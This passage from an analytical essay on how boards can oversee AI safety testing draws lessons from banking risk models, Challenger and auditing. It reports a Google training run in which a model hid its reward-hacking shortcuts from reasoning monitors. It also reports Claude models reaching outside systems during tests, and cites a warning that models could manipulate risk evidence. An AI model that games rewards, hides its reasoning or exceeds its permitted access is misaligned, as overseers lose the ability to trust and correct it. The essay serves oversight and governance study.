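Most cases will fall in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the number of trials, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions of each scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 100 versions and a correlation of only 0.1, the 10,000 trials are equivalent to about 917 independent ones, which raises the ceiling on daily failures from 30,000 to about 327,000. The developer cannot estimate the correlation from a test with no failures, because every trial had the same result. It must use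 an earlier test in which the model sometimes failed.

The bound also holds only if the trials resemble real use. Attackers have months, share tricks and concentrate on whatever the testers missed. Once one of them finds a wording that works, thousands of people can copy it within hours. Developers often fix the failures they find and rerun the same tests, and a clean second result may only mean that the model has been fitted to those tests.

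The Basel rules require banks to compare the daily profits and losses that a trading desk's risk model can explain with those from the bank's full pricing of the same holdings. If the correlation between the two falls below 0.70, the desk must stop using its model to set capital and switch to a standard formula. Safety officers would welcome a similar measure of how closely a simulated company network resembles a real one, but they would need records of real attacks to calculate it.

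### Harder tests and quieter shortcuts

Banks measure losses in money, so a $20 million loss is twice as large as a $10 million one. AI test scores have no comparable unit. As *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues, a higher score suggests that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

METR's time horizon is an attempt to supply a unit, hours of skilled human work. The unit is useful but uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, length made little difference to how hard they were for AI systems. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

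The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however the analysis was varied. But a consistent error in the human completion times, as large as the ordinary differences between people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR now estimates that the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, and an error of that size would make this 12 or 62 hours. If a developer's safety framework required stronger safeguards at 40 hours, the safety officer could not be sure whether the model had reached that threshold.

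Tests are also becoming too easy to show the upper limit of what models can do. Most tasks behind METR's original time horizon took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). Longer tasks are expensive because testers have to time human experts doing them. The post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of 50 new tasks of 32 hours each. Having two people do each task would take 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million in human time alone. Once a model passes every test, the results show a safety officer only the minimum it can do, and the officer has to guess what it cannot do.

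Work without an answer key is even harder to score. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The result may be reassuring, but it depends on the staff's opinions. Scoring a plan for a months-long cyberattack would also depend on opinion.

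A measure can also improve while the thing it measures gets worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut means earning a good grade without doing the task as intended. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

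The passage of Google's technical report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) also states that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% during the run. If the number of shortcuts rose at the same rate, every 100 at the start became 126, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to about 46. An officer whose dashboard counted suspicious words in the reasoning would have reported an improvement.

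This was a small run that Google did not use for any released model. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A director could ask whether anything in training encouraged the model to look better on the measure in the safety officer's report.

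### When banks lack good prices

Many of a bank's assets have no market price. A loan to a local bakery may never be sold, and some complicated securities trade so rarely that the bank values them with its own model and assumptions. For these assets, the risk officer relies on the bank's internal estimates, much as an AI safety officer relies on a company's internal tests.

Regulators require a bank to show that enough real prices exist for a risk factor, such as a particular interest rate, before including it in its main risk model. The European Banking Authority's *Final RTS on criteria for assessing risk factor modellability* (2020) applies this test in the EU to make sure that such factors are "sufficiently liquid and observable". Factors whose settings depend on judgement generally fail under the Basel guidance. Those that fail carry a separate capital requirement, so weak evidence costs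 the bank money. An AI developer that relies on judgement faces no comparable requirement, but it could impose one on itself by requiring stronger safeguards wherever its tests are weak.

Real prices can also be misleading. Before 2008, many banks estimated value at risk from a few calm years, and securities backed by risky mortgages had hardly any history of bad times. The models therefore implied that large losses were very unlikely. UBS, which lost heavily on such securities, counted 50 exceedances in 2008, when an accurate 99% model would have produced two or three. The backtest clearly showed that the model had failed, but only after the bank had lost the money.

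JPMorgan's "London Whale" losses of 2012 show how insiders can weaken market evidence even where it exists. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, had made enormous bets on the creditworthiness of companies, and one of its London traders got the nickname from the size of his positions. In January the bets pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit for four days. At the end of that month the office adopted a new risk model that roughly halved its value at risk, from $132 million to $66 million, although the bets had not become any safer.

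JPMorgan's own investigation later found that staff ran the new model through spreadsheets, copying some of the data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the measured volatility. The bank went back to the old model in May and restated the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

Meanwhile the traders changed how they valued the bets. Dealers quote one price for buying and another for selling, and the office had usually used a figure near the middle. Early in 2012 it began using figures closer to whichever end made its losses look smaller. By mid-March the difference between the two methods was $432 million, according to a trader's own spreadsheet. The office's internal price checkers let most of this pass, but the banks on the other side of the trades demanded collateral based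 on their own valuations, and the disputes reached about $690 million. JPMorgan eventually lost at least $6.2 billion and cut its reported profit for the first quarter by $459 million.

A risk officer with market data can still be badly wrong, especially if the people taking the risk also choose the model and the prices. But at JPMorgan, rival banks with money at stake objected within months and demanded $690 million. If a test team scores a borderline transcript as harmless, no outsider with money at stake will challenge the score.

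### Operational risk, aviation and nuclear power

A bank's chief risk officer also deals with operational risk, the danger of losses from outside events or from failures of people, processes or systems. It includes fraud, cyberattacks and spreadsheet errors like JPMorgan's. No market sets a daily price for operational risk, and the worst losses are rare.

Regulators once let banks use their own models to set capital for operational risk. The models had to estimate a yearly loss so large that a bank would exceed it in only 1 year out of 1,000, often from about five years of the bank's own data. A backtest would have had to cover a thousand years to include, on average, one year with a larger loss. In 2017 the Basel Committee decided to replace these models with a standard formula, partly because banks' methods varied so much that nobody could compare the results.

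*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration wants catastrophic failure conditions to be even rarer, occurring less than once per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through flight tests alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers instead test the parts and combine the results. If either of two independent systems can keep the aircraft flying, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours.

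Nuclear engineers do something similar with probabilistic risk assessment. They start with an event such as a broken pipe and trace what could follow, then start with a disaster and work back to its possible causes. The method suits accidents that are too severe to learn about by letting them happen. Developers could use it for the steps around a model, such as whether a filter catches an attack or a guard notices an intrusion. It works less well inside the model, because engineers know how pumps fail and can count failures at hundreds of plants, but nobody has comparable knowledge of the parts of a neural network. Two safeguards built on similar models may well miss the same attack, too.

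Operational risk seems the closest comparison to internal AI tests, because data is scarce in both and, in the case of fraud, the subject also reacts to being measured. Dishonest traders behave well when auditors visit, so many banks make traders take two consecutive weeks of leave, during which colleagues handle their positions and may find anything they were hiding. A board that hires a safety officer from banking should probably prefer someone who worked on fraud to someone who worked on bond prices. Nuclear power is a better guide than operational risk to how cautious a developer should be when the possible harm is enormous.

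### Substitutes for market prices

Outside evaluators are the obvious substitute, because the evidence then comes from someone other than the developer. But they depend on the developer for access, and sometimes for permission to publish. METR stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. That doesn't justify withholding the evidence from Anthropic's own directors, who could ask for the unredacted version.

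METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version wouldn't settle everything. Evaluators also have to trust some of what a developer tells them, whereas a bank's risk officer doesn't need a bond's issuer to confirm the market price. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, for example, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the results were not misleading (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

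Insurance prices are closer to market data, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. If an insurer charges $5 million a year for $500 million of cover against damage from a model, it presumably thinks the chance of a full payout is below 1% a year. But the price reflects only what the insurer might have to pay, and a $500 million policy leaves out 99% of the loss from a disaster costing $50 billion. Insurers also base prices largely on past claims, and severe AI accidents have so far produced very few. They can exclude whatever they don't understand, though a refusal to insure would still be worth reporting to the board.

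Incident records give the safety officer some real outcomes. NASA's aviation reporting program is a good model. Since 1976, it has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, so airlines can learn from a bad landing that hurt nobody. A shared record of near misses at AI developers would give each safety officer more cases than any one company has. But people can only report what they notice. A rise in reports may mean that models are getting worse or that staff are paying more attention, and nobody could have reported the silent shortcuts in Google's training run without examining the solutions.

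Monitoring of real use is the closest equivalent to a bank's daily profit and loss. It produces data every day on what customers and attackers do, and at 100 million uses a day it quickly produces more than any test. A developer can estimate how many attacks the monitors miss by planting some itself. If the monitors catch 150 of 200 planted attacks, or 75%, then 30 real detections suggest about 40 real attacks. This estimate holds only if real attacks are as easy to spot as the planted ones, and clever attackers will try to make theirs harder to spot. The developer also cannot see what people do with an answer after they close the window, or how they use any model whose weights it has released.

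Data from real use can also show how well tests predict performance at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures from OpenAI and Google on how well AI did the companies' internal work. For tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough because office work differs from benchmark tasks. In this case, the tests overstated how capable models were at work. For a safety officer, that is a safer error than understating it, but future tests may not err in the same direction.

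Recording forecasts before tests would be the easiest substitute for market data, and a developer could start this month. Before each evaluation, the safety officer would write down a range that should contain the result 90% of the time, and someone outside the safety team would keep the record. Over 60 forecasts, about 6 results should fall outside their ranges. If the forecasts are independent and the ranges are sound, 12 or more misses would happen only about 1.5% of the time. The board could then treat 12 misses roughly as a bank supervisor treats a bad backtest, by asking for an explanation and a wider margin of safety.

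A good record on such forecasts would show that the officer understands the tests, even if the tests have little to do with the danger. Some forecasts should therefore cover what happens after release, such as how many accounts the company will ban for hacking in the first 90 days. If the officer expected between 20 and 60 and the company bans 400, the directors have good reason to ask what else the tests missed.

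## Raw or analysed test results

Directors can use a forecast record to judge how far to trust the safety officer, but they also need some information about the tests themselves. They could receive every record a test produced, a one-line recommendation, or something in between.

### One result in five forms

Suppose the invented break-in test, in which the model succeeded in 4 of 50 attempts, had more detailed results. The model had one hour in 25 of the attempts and four hours in the other 25. Five of the four-hour attempts crashed because the simulated network went down, and all 4 successes came from the other 20 four-hour attempts. In 7 of the failures, the model had already stolen an administrator's password when time ran out. In another failure, it wrote that the network looked like a test and stopped trying.

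| What directors receive | What it contains here | What a director could notice | What a director would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcripts and logs | Every command and reply, perhaps 2,000 pages | The 7 stolen passwords and the abandoned attempt | Anything the team never tested, and most of the rest without weeks to read |
| Complete score table, with settings and failed runs | 50 rows giving the time limit, the outcome and any crash | All the successes came in four-hour attempts | The stolen passwords, because the table counts those attempts as plain failures |
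| Technical report | 15 pages, with a success rate of 8%, a plausible range of 2% to 19%, and the crashes in an appendix | The estimate is rough | Any pattern the authors did not look for, such as the effect of the time limit |
| Summary with a risk rating | "Cyber: moderate. 8% success, below threshold" | The model sometimes succeeds | How rough the estimate is, and whether anyone disagreed |
| Bare recommendation | "Release with existing safeguards" | Somebody favours release | That there was a result to discuss |

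The score table comes close to confirming the officer's suspicion that a patient attacker would do better. The model succeeded in 1 in 5 of the four-hour attempts that finished and in none of the one-hour attempts. If the time limit made no difference, all four successes would fall in the longer group only about 3% of the time. A director who reads only the summary doesn't see these results and has only the officer's opinion to go on.

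The score table's fifty rows fit on two pages, and a director can sort them by time limit without knowing anything about hacking. A board that wants only one thing beyond the summary should probably ask for this table.

### The case for analysis

At two minutes a page, a director would need 67 hours to read 2,000 pages of results from one test of one model. Real records are far longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts for cases where its Claude models had reached the internet during tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to spend one minute on each flagged transcript. A person or a program therefore has to choose what a director reads.

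Raw scores can also mislead. A director may be alarmed that a model scores 80% on a virology quiz, unless an analyst adds that last year's model scored 79% and that students with a textbook score 85%. A single transcript can mislead even more, because it is vivid. In the four incidents Anthropic found, Claude broke into real outside systems. Its instructions had described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A director who read the commands without knowing this might reasonably conclude that the model had decided to attack a stranger.

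However, the people who supply the context have a stake in it. According to a critic's list reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic wrote to Congress that the misconfiguration best explained the incidents and that it did not regard them as evidence of "misaligned goals", but later walked the letter back. Dario Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration was real, and directors needed to know about it. But whether it fully explained the model's behaviour was a judgement, which a director could test only by seeing what the model did.

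### The case for raw records

Small omissions add up as test results are passed up to the board, even when nobody means to hide anything. If five people in turn each leave out the least convenient tenth of what they receive, the board gets 59% (0.9⁵) of the original results.

Preparing raw records for someone else can also reveal things that the company's own analysis missed, even before the recipient reads them. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The AI agent it used to search for relevant records had overlooked a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident.

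AI models now do some of the analysis. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts in the wider search, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy warns that once AI can automate much of a company's research, models may produce much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Directors would then want people, or at least a different company's model, to reread some of the original records.

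### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber O-rings had failed to seal in the cold.

The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center not to launch if the O-rings were colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Marshall's managers challenged them sharply. Thiokol's managers asked to talk privately. During that discussion, one of them told the vice-president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, the company recommended launching, and one of its managers signed a page saying so.

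The NASA officials who gave final approval received, in effect, only a recommendation. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, found that these officials did not know about Thiokol's original written advice, the engineers' continuing opposition or the recent history of O-ring trouble. It thought they would have been highly unlikely to launch if they had known all the facts.

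The commission also criticised how the people on the call had used the data. They had compared the temperatures of only the flights with damaged O-rings, which showed no clear pattern because damage had occurred on warm days too. Adding the undamaged flights revealed a pattern. O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above. The engineers had access to the raw records and were right about the danger, but in a few hours and under pressure they did not produce the table that would have made their case. This is a good reason to give directors the results of failed and successful runs together.

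The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), concluded that Marshall's managers had followed NASA's reporting rules, which makes a similar disaster harder to prevent than if someone had plainly lied. The managers believed they had settled the safety question at their own level, and everyone had come to accept slight damage after years of flights that returned safely with it. The shuttle also had hundreds of parts whose failure could destroy it, and senior officials could not hear every engineer's worry about each one. An AI developer's board has a similar problem, so requiring staff to report any unresolved objection from the people who ran the test seems more practical than requiring them to report every worry.

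### When managers choose the test

Managers who choose which test to run can mislead a board even if they report every result accurately. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow set out the mathematics in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In their main example, a judge convicts only if guilt is more likely than not, and 30% of defendants are guilty. A prosecutor who picks the right investigation and truthfully reports its findings can get 60% of defendants convicted.

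The same reasoning applies to a board that releases a model only if it is at least 80% likely to be safe. Suppose that 60 of every 100 models are safe. Without a test, the board releases none. Managers want to release as many as possible, so they design a test that every safe model passes and that some unsafe ones pass too. If q is the share of unsafe models that pass, then the chance that a model which has passed is safe is

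0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4q).

The managers raise q until exactly 80% of the models that pass are safe, which gives q = 0.375. All 60 safe models pass, and so do 15 of the 40 unsafe ones. So 75% of models pass, and one in five of those is unsafe. The directors know this and still approve every model that passes, because they only require an 80% chance that it is safe.

A board with that standard implicitly counts one unsafe release as being as bad as four safe releases are good. The managers' test therefore gives the board a net benefit of 60 − 4 × 15 = 0, the same as if it had never tested or released anything, and the managers get the whole benefit of the test.

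| Test, per 100 models | Safe models released | Unsafe models released | Unsafe share of releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | None released |
| Managers choose the test | 60 | 15 | 20% |
| Board chooses a perfect test | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Board chooses a test that misses one unsafe model in ten | 60 | 4 | 6% |
| Managers run their test five times and show only the best result | 60 | 36 | 38% |

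Raw results would help the board only if the leniency was in the pass mark rather than in the tasks. If the managers set a low pass mark on a rigorous test, the individual scores would separate the 15 unsafe models from the safe ones, and directors who saw the scores could set their own mark. If the tasks were too easy, the transcripts of safe and unsafe models would look alike. The board would learn nothing more by reading them, so it would need a say in the test before anyone ran it.

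The last row of the table breaks the model's assumption that managers commit to a test and report whatever it shows. If the five runs are independent, an unsafe model passes at least one of them about 90% of the time. A board that believes there was only one run will approve the model whenever this happens. A complete list of runs would reveal the selective reporting.

Several other assumptions favour one side or the other. Directors know exactly how lenient the test is and update their beliefs correctly, which real directors rarely could. Managers can adjust the leniency as finely as they like, which real testers can't. Managers also gain from every release, safe or not. Some real managers would surely expect to lose more from an unsafe release than they gain, and they would choose the perfect test themselves.

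If the board in the model raises its standard to 90%, the managers can get only about 7 unsafe models approved instead of 15, because approval requires a more convincing test. If the directors are already 85% confident before any test and require only 80%, the managers do best by testing nothing, so the board gets no new evidence.

### When a stricter board hears less

Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira reach a less encouraging result in *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), which models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who shares information gets better advice, but also gives the directors more reason and ability to interfere. An independent board interferes more, so the chief executive may tell it less, and shareholders can be better off with a friendlier board.

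Adams and Ferreira's argument is theoretical, like Kamenica and Gentzkow's, and the two seem to conflict over whether strictness helps. They differ in what happens when managers withhold information. In the release model, the board says no unless it sees good evidence, so managers who keep quiet get nothing. In Adams and Ferreira's model, the chief executive can usually proceed without telling the board much, and loses only the board's advice.

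Developers' boards look more like the second case. Anthropic's directors ordinarily learn of decisions after executives have made them, and OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but its approval may not be required. Executives might therefore give shorter briefings to a committee known for halting releases. If the riskiest models needed the committee's approval, executives would gain nothing by withholding information, though releases would be slower. A safety officer who reports directly to the board also weakens the chief executive's control over what the board hears, although managers could respond by telling the officer less.

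### What METR saw in October 2026

METR's reviews of Anthropic offer a rare chance to compare what outsiders concluded from different versions of the same evidence. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the internal version of the August report, with no raw records beyond what it contained. They described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. After hearing its comments, the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

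Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

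After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, Jurkovic and colleagues thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The rating stayed at "low", but the reason for it changed, which a summary giving only the rating would not show. The change matters to a director because a low risk that depends on good monitoring may last for several models, while one that depends on limited capabilities will not last long when those capabilities improve every few months.

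The reviewers still relied on examples that Anthropic had picked. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz views the document favourably on the condition that the company did not silently leave out the worst, which outsiders have little choice but to assume.

In a separate and much deeper assessment, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The public Risk Report put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, described it as more likely too high than too low, and added that an overall speedup above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

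The public wording was accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. But under Anthropic's policy, its models can cross the danger threshold for automated research if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Someone who read only the public sentence would have thought the company was comfortably short of that point, when the private sentence showed that it might already be there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

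METR remained uncertain even with more access. Brinsa reports that most of the METR team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and by then its Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. When informed people who have seen the same records still differ this much, directors should hear the range of estimates as well as the central estimate.

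### Mixed designs

Few boards would want only transcripts or only a recommendation, and most workable arrangements combine an analysed report with some way of checking it.

Giving directors the right to see raw records on request takes almost no effort. Directors of Delaware corporations largely have this right already, but they need to know which records exist to use it. An index of every run, including crashed and repeated ones, would let a director ask for a specific run by number. Most of the benefit may come even if directors never use the right, because people write more carefully when a reader might check their work.

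A technical adviser whom the committee hires, pays and can dismiss would use the right more often. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 already lets audit committees of listed American companies hire independent advisers at the company's expense, and a board could give its safety committee the same power. The adviser would need access to the logs without asking the test team, and Anthropic has shown that a developer can arrange this for outsiders. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that from 15 October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same use of internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company hardware and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. An adviser to the board would need less access. However, a single adviser can be wrong, or may hope for a better-paid job at the company later.

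Random sampling makes the adviser's reading manageable. Ten transcripts drawn at random from the fifty invented ones would include at least one of the 4 successes about 60% of the time. A better plan is to read all 4 successes, all 5 crashes and a random ten of the remaining 41. Those ten would include at least one of the 7 stolen passwords about 88% of the time. At 40 pages each, the 19 transcripts would take about 25 hours to read, which fits into the week before release.

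Random sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If each of the three incidents that Anthropic first found appeared in a single transcript out of 141,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 2% chance of including any of them. Directors should use samples to check whether a summary describes typical attempts fairly, and rely on targeted scans to find rare, serious incidents. The adviser should also draw the sample from the automatic log, because a list compiled by the test team may omit runs the team forgot.

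Attaching written dissent takes even less effort, and NASA's senior officials would have learned from it that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. Anthropic already sends its board the internal feedback on each Risk Report. An empty dissent page can mean that staff agreed, were afraid to object or had too little time, so it would help to list who read the draft and how long they had. Dissent also carries less weight if every report comes with thirty pages of it, so the officer could mark the two or three objections that would change the decision if they were right.

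Getting two independent analyses of the results is the most expensive option and gives the strongest check. Bowman, Wagner and others (2025) set a precedent when they released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* with an internal review by two colleagues and an external review by METR. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR's evaluators read the redacted and unredacted drafts and the unredacted internal review, and interviewed staff, so they could judge whether the redactions would mislead a reader.

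Second analyses sometimes disagree. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. Two months later, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR published its original review and an updated one, with an appendix explaining the differences. When a safety officer's report changes between drafts, a board could ask for both versions and a similar explanation.

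Two analysts' findings are less independent when they rely on the same evidence. If each has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw and they work separately from the raw records, both will miss it 9% of the time, but they will always miss it if they both work from a summary that leaves it out. Even separate access to the transcripts will not help if the test was too easy to reveal the flaw.

For an ordinary release, it would be sensible to give every director the analysed report, the two-page score table and any dissent, and to have an adviser read a sample of the raw results. A full second analysis makes more sense when a result is close to a threshold or when the company could not undo the decision, for example if it plans to publish the model's weights. The committee or its adviser should also approve the test plan and the pass mark before the first run, because nothing else in the package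 deals with a test that managers have made too easy.

### Security, confidentiality and lawsuits

Some raw results are dangerous in themselves. A transcript of a successful break-in may contain a working attack, and one from a biological test may contain instructions that the safeguards exist to block. Outside directors have other employers and use ordinary laptops, so sending them this material risks a leak. Most of them need only the score table, which shows how often the model succeeded but leaves out the dangerous details.

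Gomez and colleagues discuss the same problem for internal auditors. They distinguish four levels of information, from organisation charts, through written procedures and staff interviews, to logs and code. Access to logs and code gives the best assurance but carries the greatest security risk. Their options for managing that risk include tiers of access, a secure "clean room" for sensitive material, and permissions that expire or limit how much a person can retrieve. A board's adviser could read the worst transcripts in such a room and take out only notes. The company should record who opened what, but the chief executive should not be able to use that record to see what the adviser is investigating.

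Sharing test results with directors poses less risk to commercial secrets than sharing them with advisers who also work for competitors, because directors owe the company a duty of confidentiality. At a listed company, a result that could delay a major release may affect the share price, so anyone who sees it may have to stop trading the company's shares.

Sending the board raw test results creates a legal risk that is hard to weigh. If a director receives 2,000 pages, reads none of them and approves the release, there will be a record that the director was given any warning they contained. Managers could exploit this by sending everything, burying an awkward result on page 1,400 and later saying that the board had it. The officer should therefore have to name the most important results, and sending the full records should never count as reporting them.

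In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege protects communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. Lawyers may still suggest routing the results through the legal department, but this would not make the facts privileged. A lawyer's advice about the 4 in 50 may stay secret, but copying a lawyer on an email does not protect the fact that the model broke in four times. Deleting the logs would be worse, since courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit. If the records will exist anyway, keeping them from the directors gives the directors little legal protection.

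## What a safety officer can attest

Once the directors have the test results, they may want someone to vouch for the results in writing. An attestation is only as reliable as the signer's knowledge of what it covers, so its wording matters more than the signature.

### Four statements an officer might sign

The easiest statement for a safety officer to attest is that the testers followed the required procedure. An outsider can check this against the approved test plan, the model's version number, the times of the runs and a record of any departures from the plan. But the statement can be true even if the test was poor. For example, the testers may have followed a plan that allowed the model four hours when a real attacker would take a week.

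It is harder for the officer to attest that the directors have all the results, because the officer has to know about test attempts that nobody mentioned. The best evidence is an automatic log that the testers cannot edit. If the log lists 57 attempts and the board's table has 50, the officer has to account for the other seven before signing. An engineer who tests a private copy of the model may leave no entry, so an honest officer vouches only for "every attempt in the log up to 3 May".

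The officer could also state that, in their judgement, a risk is below a certain level. The level has to be a number for a particular harm over a particular period, because hardly any event could prove "low" wrong. The evidence for the statement is the results, the reasoning from them to the estimate, and the officer's record on earlier forecasts.

In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a case about share-offering documents, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the speaker leaves out important facts about how they formed it. An officer who writes "I judge the risk to be below 5%" should therefore add what they examined and what they did not.

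Some of these judgements will be wrong even if the officer is good at the job. An officer who signs 20 independent statements, each with a 95% chance of being right, has a 64% chance of getting at least one wrong. If the board dismisses the officer after the first mistake, it will soon have an officer who signs nothing definite.

The statement "The model is safe" covers every user, every attack and every day after release. Even 10,000 clean trials are consistent with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, and the model in the invented case has already broken into a network four times. The statement might be true of a weak model that sorts invoices on a sealed computer. An officer who calls a frontier model "safe" usually means "safe enough for this use, in my judgement", and should write that instead.

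### Reports, approvals, assurance and safety cases

In a risk report, a developer explains what it knows about a danger, often at length and with much uncertainty. In an attestation, one named person vouches for a few specific claims. An approval is a decision to allow a release. An officer can truthfully attest that a table of results is complete and still refuse to approve the release, or can approve it without attesting to anything.

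Assurance comes from someone other than the person who made the statement, and auditors distinguish two levels of it. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to give a positive opinion, such as "the table is complete in all material respects", with high confidence but not certainty. For limited assurance, they do less work and conclude only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest the table is incomplete. With the invented results, an auditor giving reasonable assurance might copy the log directly from the server, match it to the table and try to run an attempt that the log misses. An auditor giving limited assurance might interview the testers and look for inconsistencies.

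Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of outside assurance that developers comply with their own safety frameworks. The outside checks they found mostly covered particular model tests and security certifications. Six companies have promised under the White House accord to hire external auditors, which may change this.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. It breaks its main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) sorts the arguments a developer could make into four kinds: the model cannot cause the harm, outside controls would stop it, the model would behave well even if it could cause the harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Four successful break-ins badly weaken the argument that the model cannot cause the harm, so the invented developer would have to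 show that its safeguards stop attackers.

Signing a safety case does not make it good. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that its safety case had become a paperwork exercise, because everyone assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. The manufacturer had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified". The independent adviser, QinetiQ, signed off on the work without reading the manufacturer's reports.

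### What developers sign now

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve each Risk Report, which is more than other developers are known to promise. But Anthropic's policy does not require a signed statement that the results are complete or that a risk is below a given number. It is unclear whether other developers' officers sign anything for their boards.

At listed developers, the chief executive and the finance chief sign the financial reports, and their signatures cover any claims about AI safety in those reports. The same two officers at Anthropic will have to do this after its listing.

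A published safety attestation would also have some legal force in California, because SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley certificates

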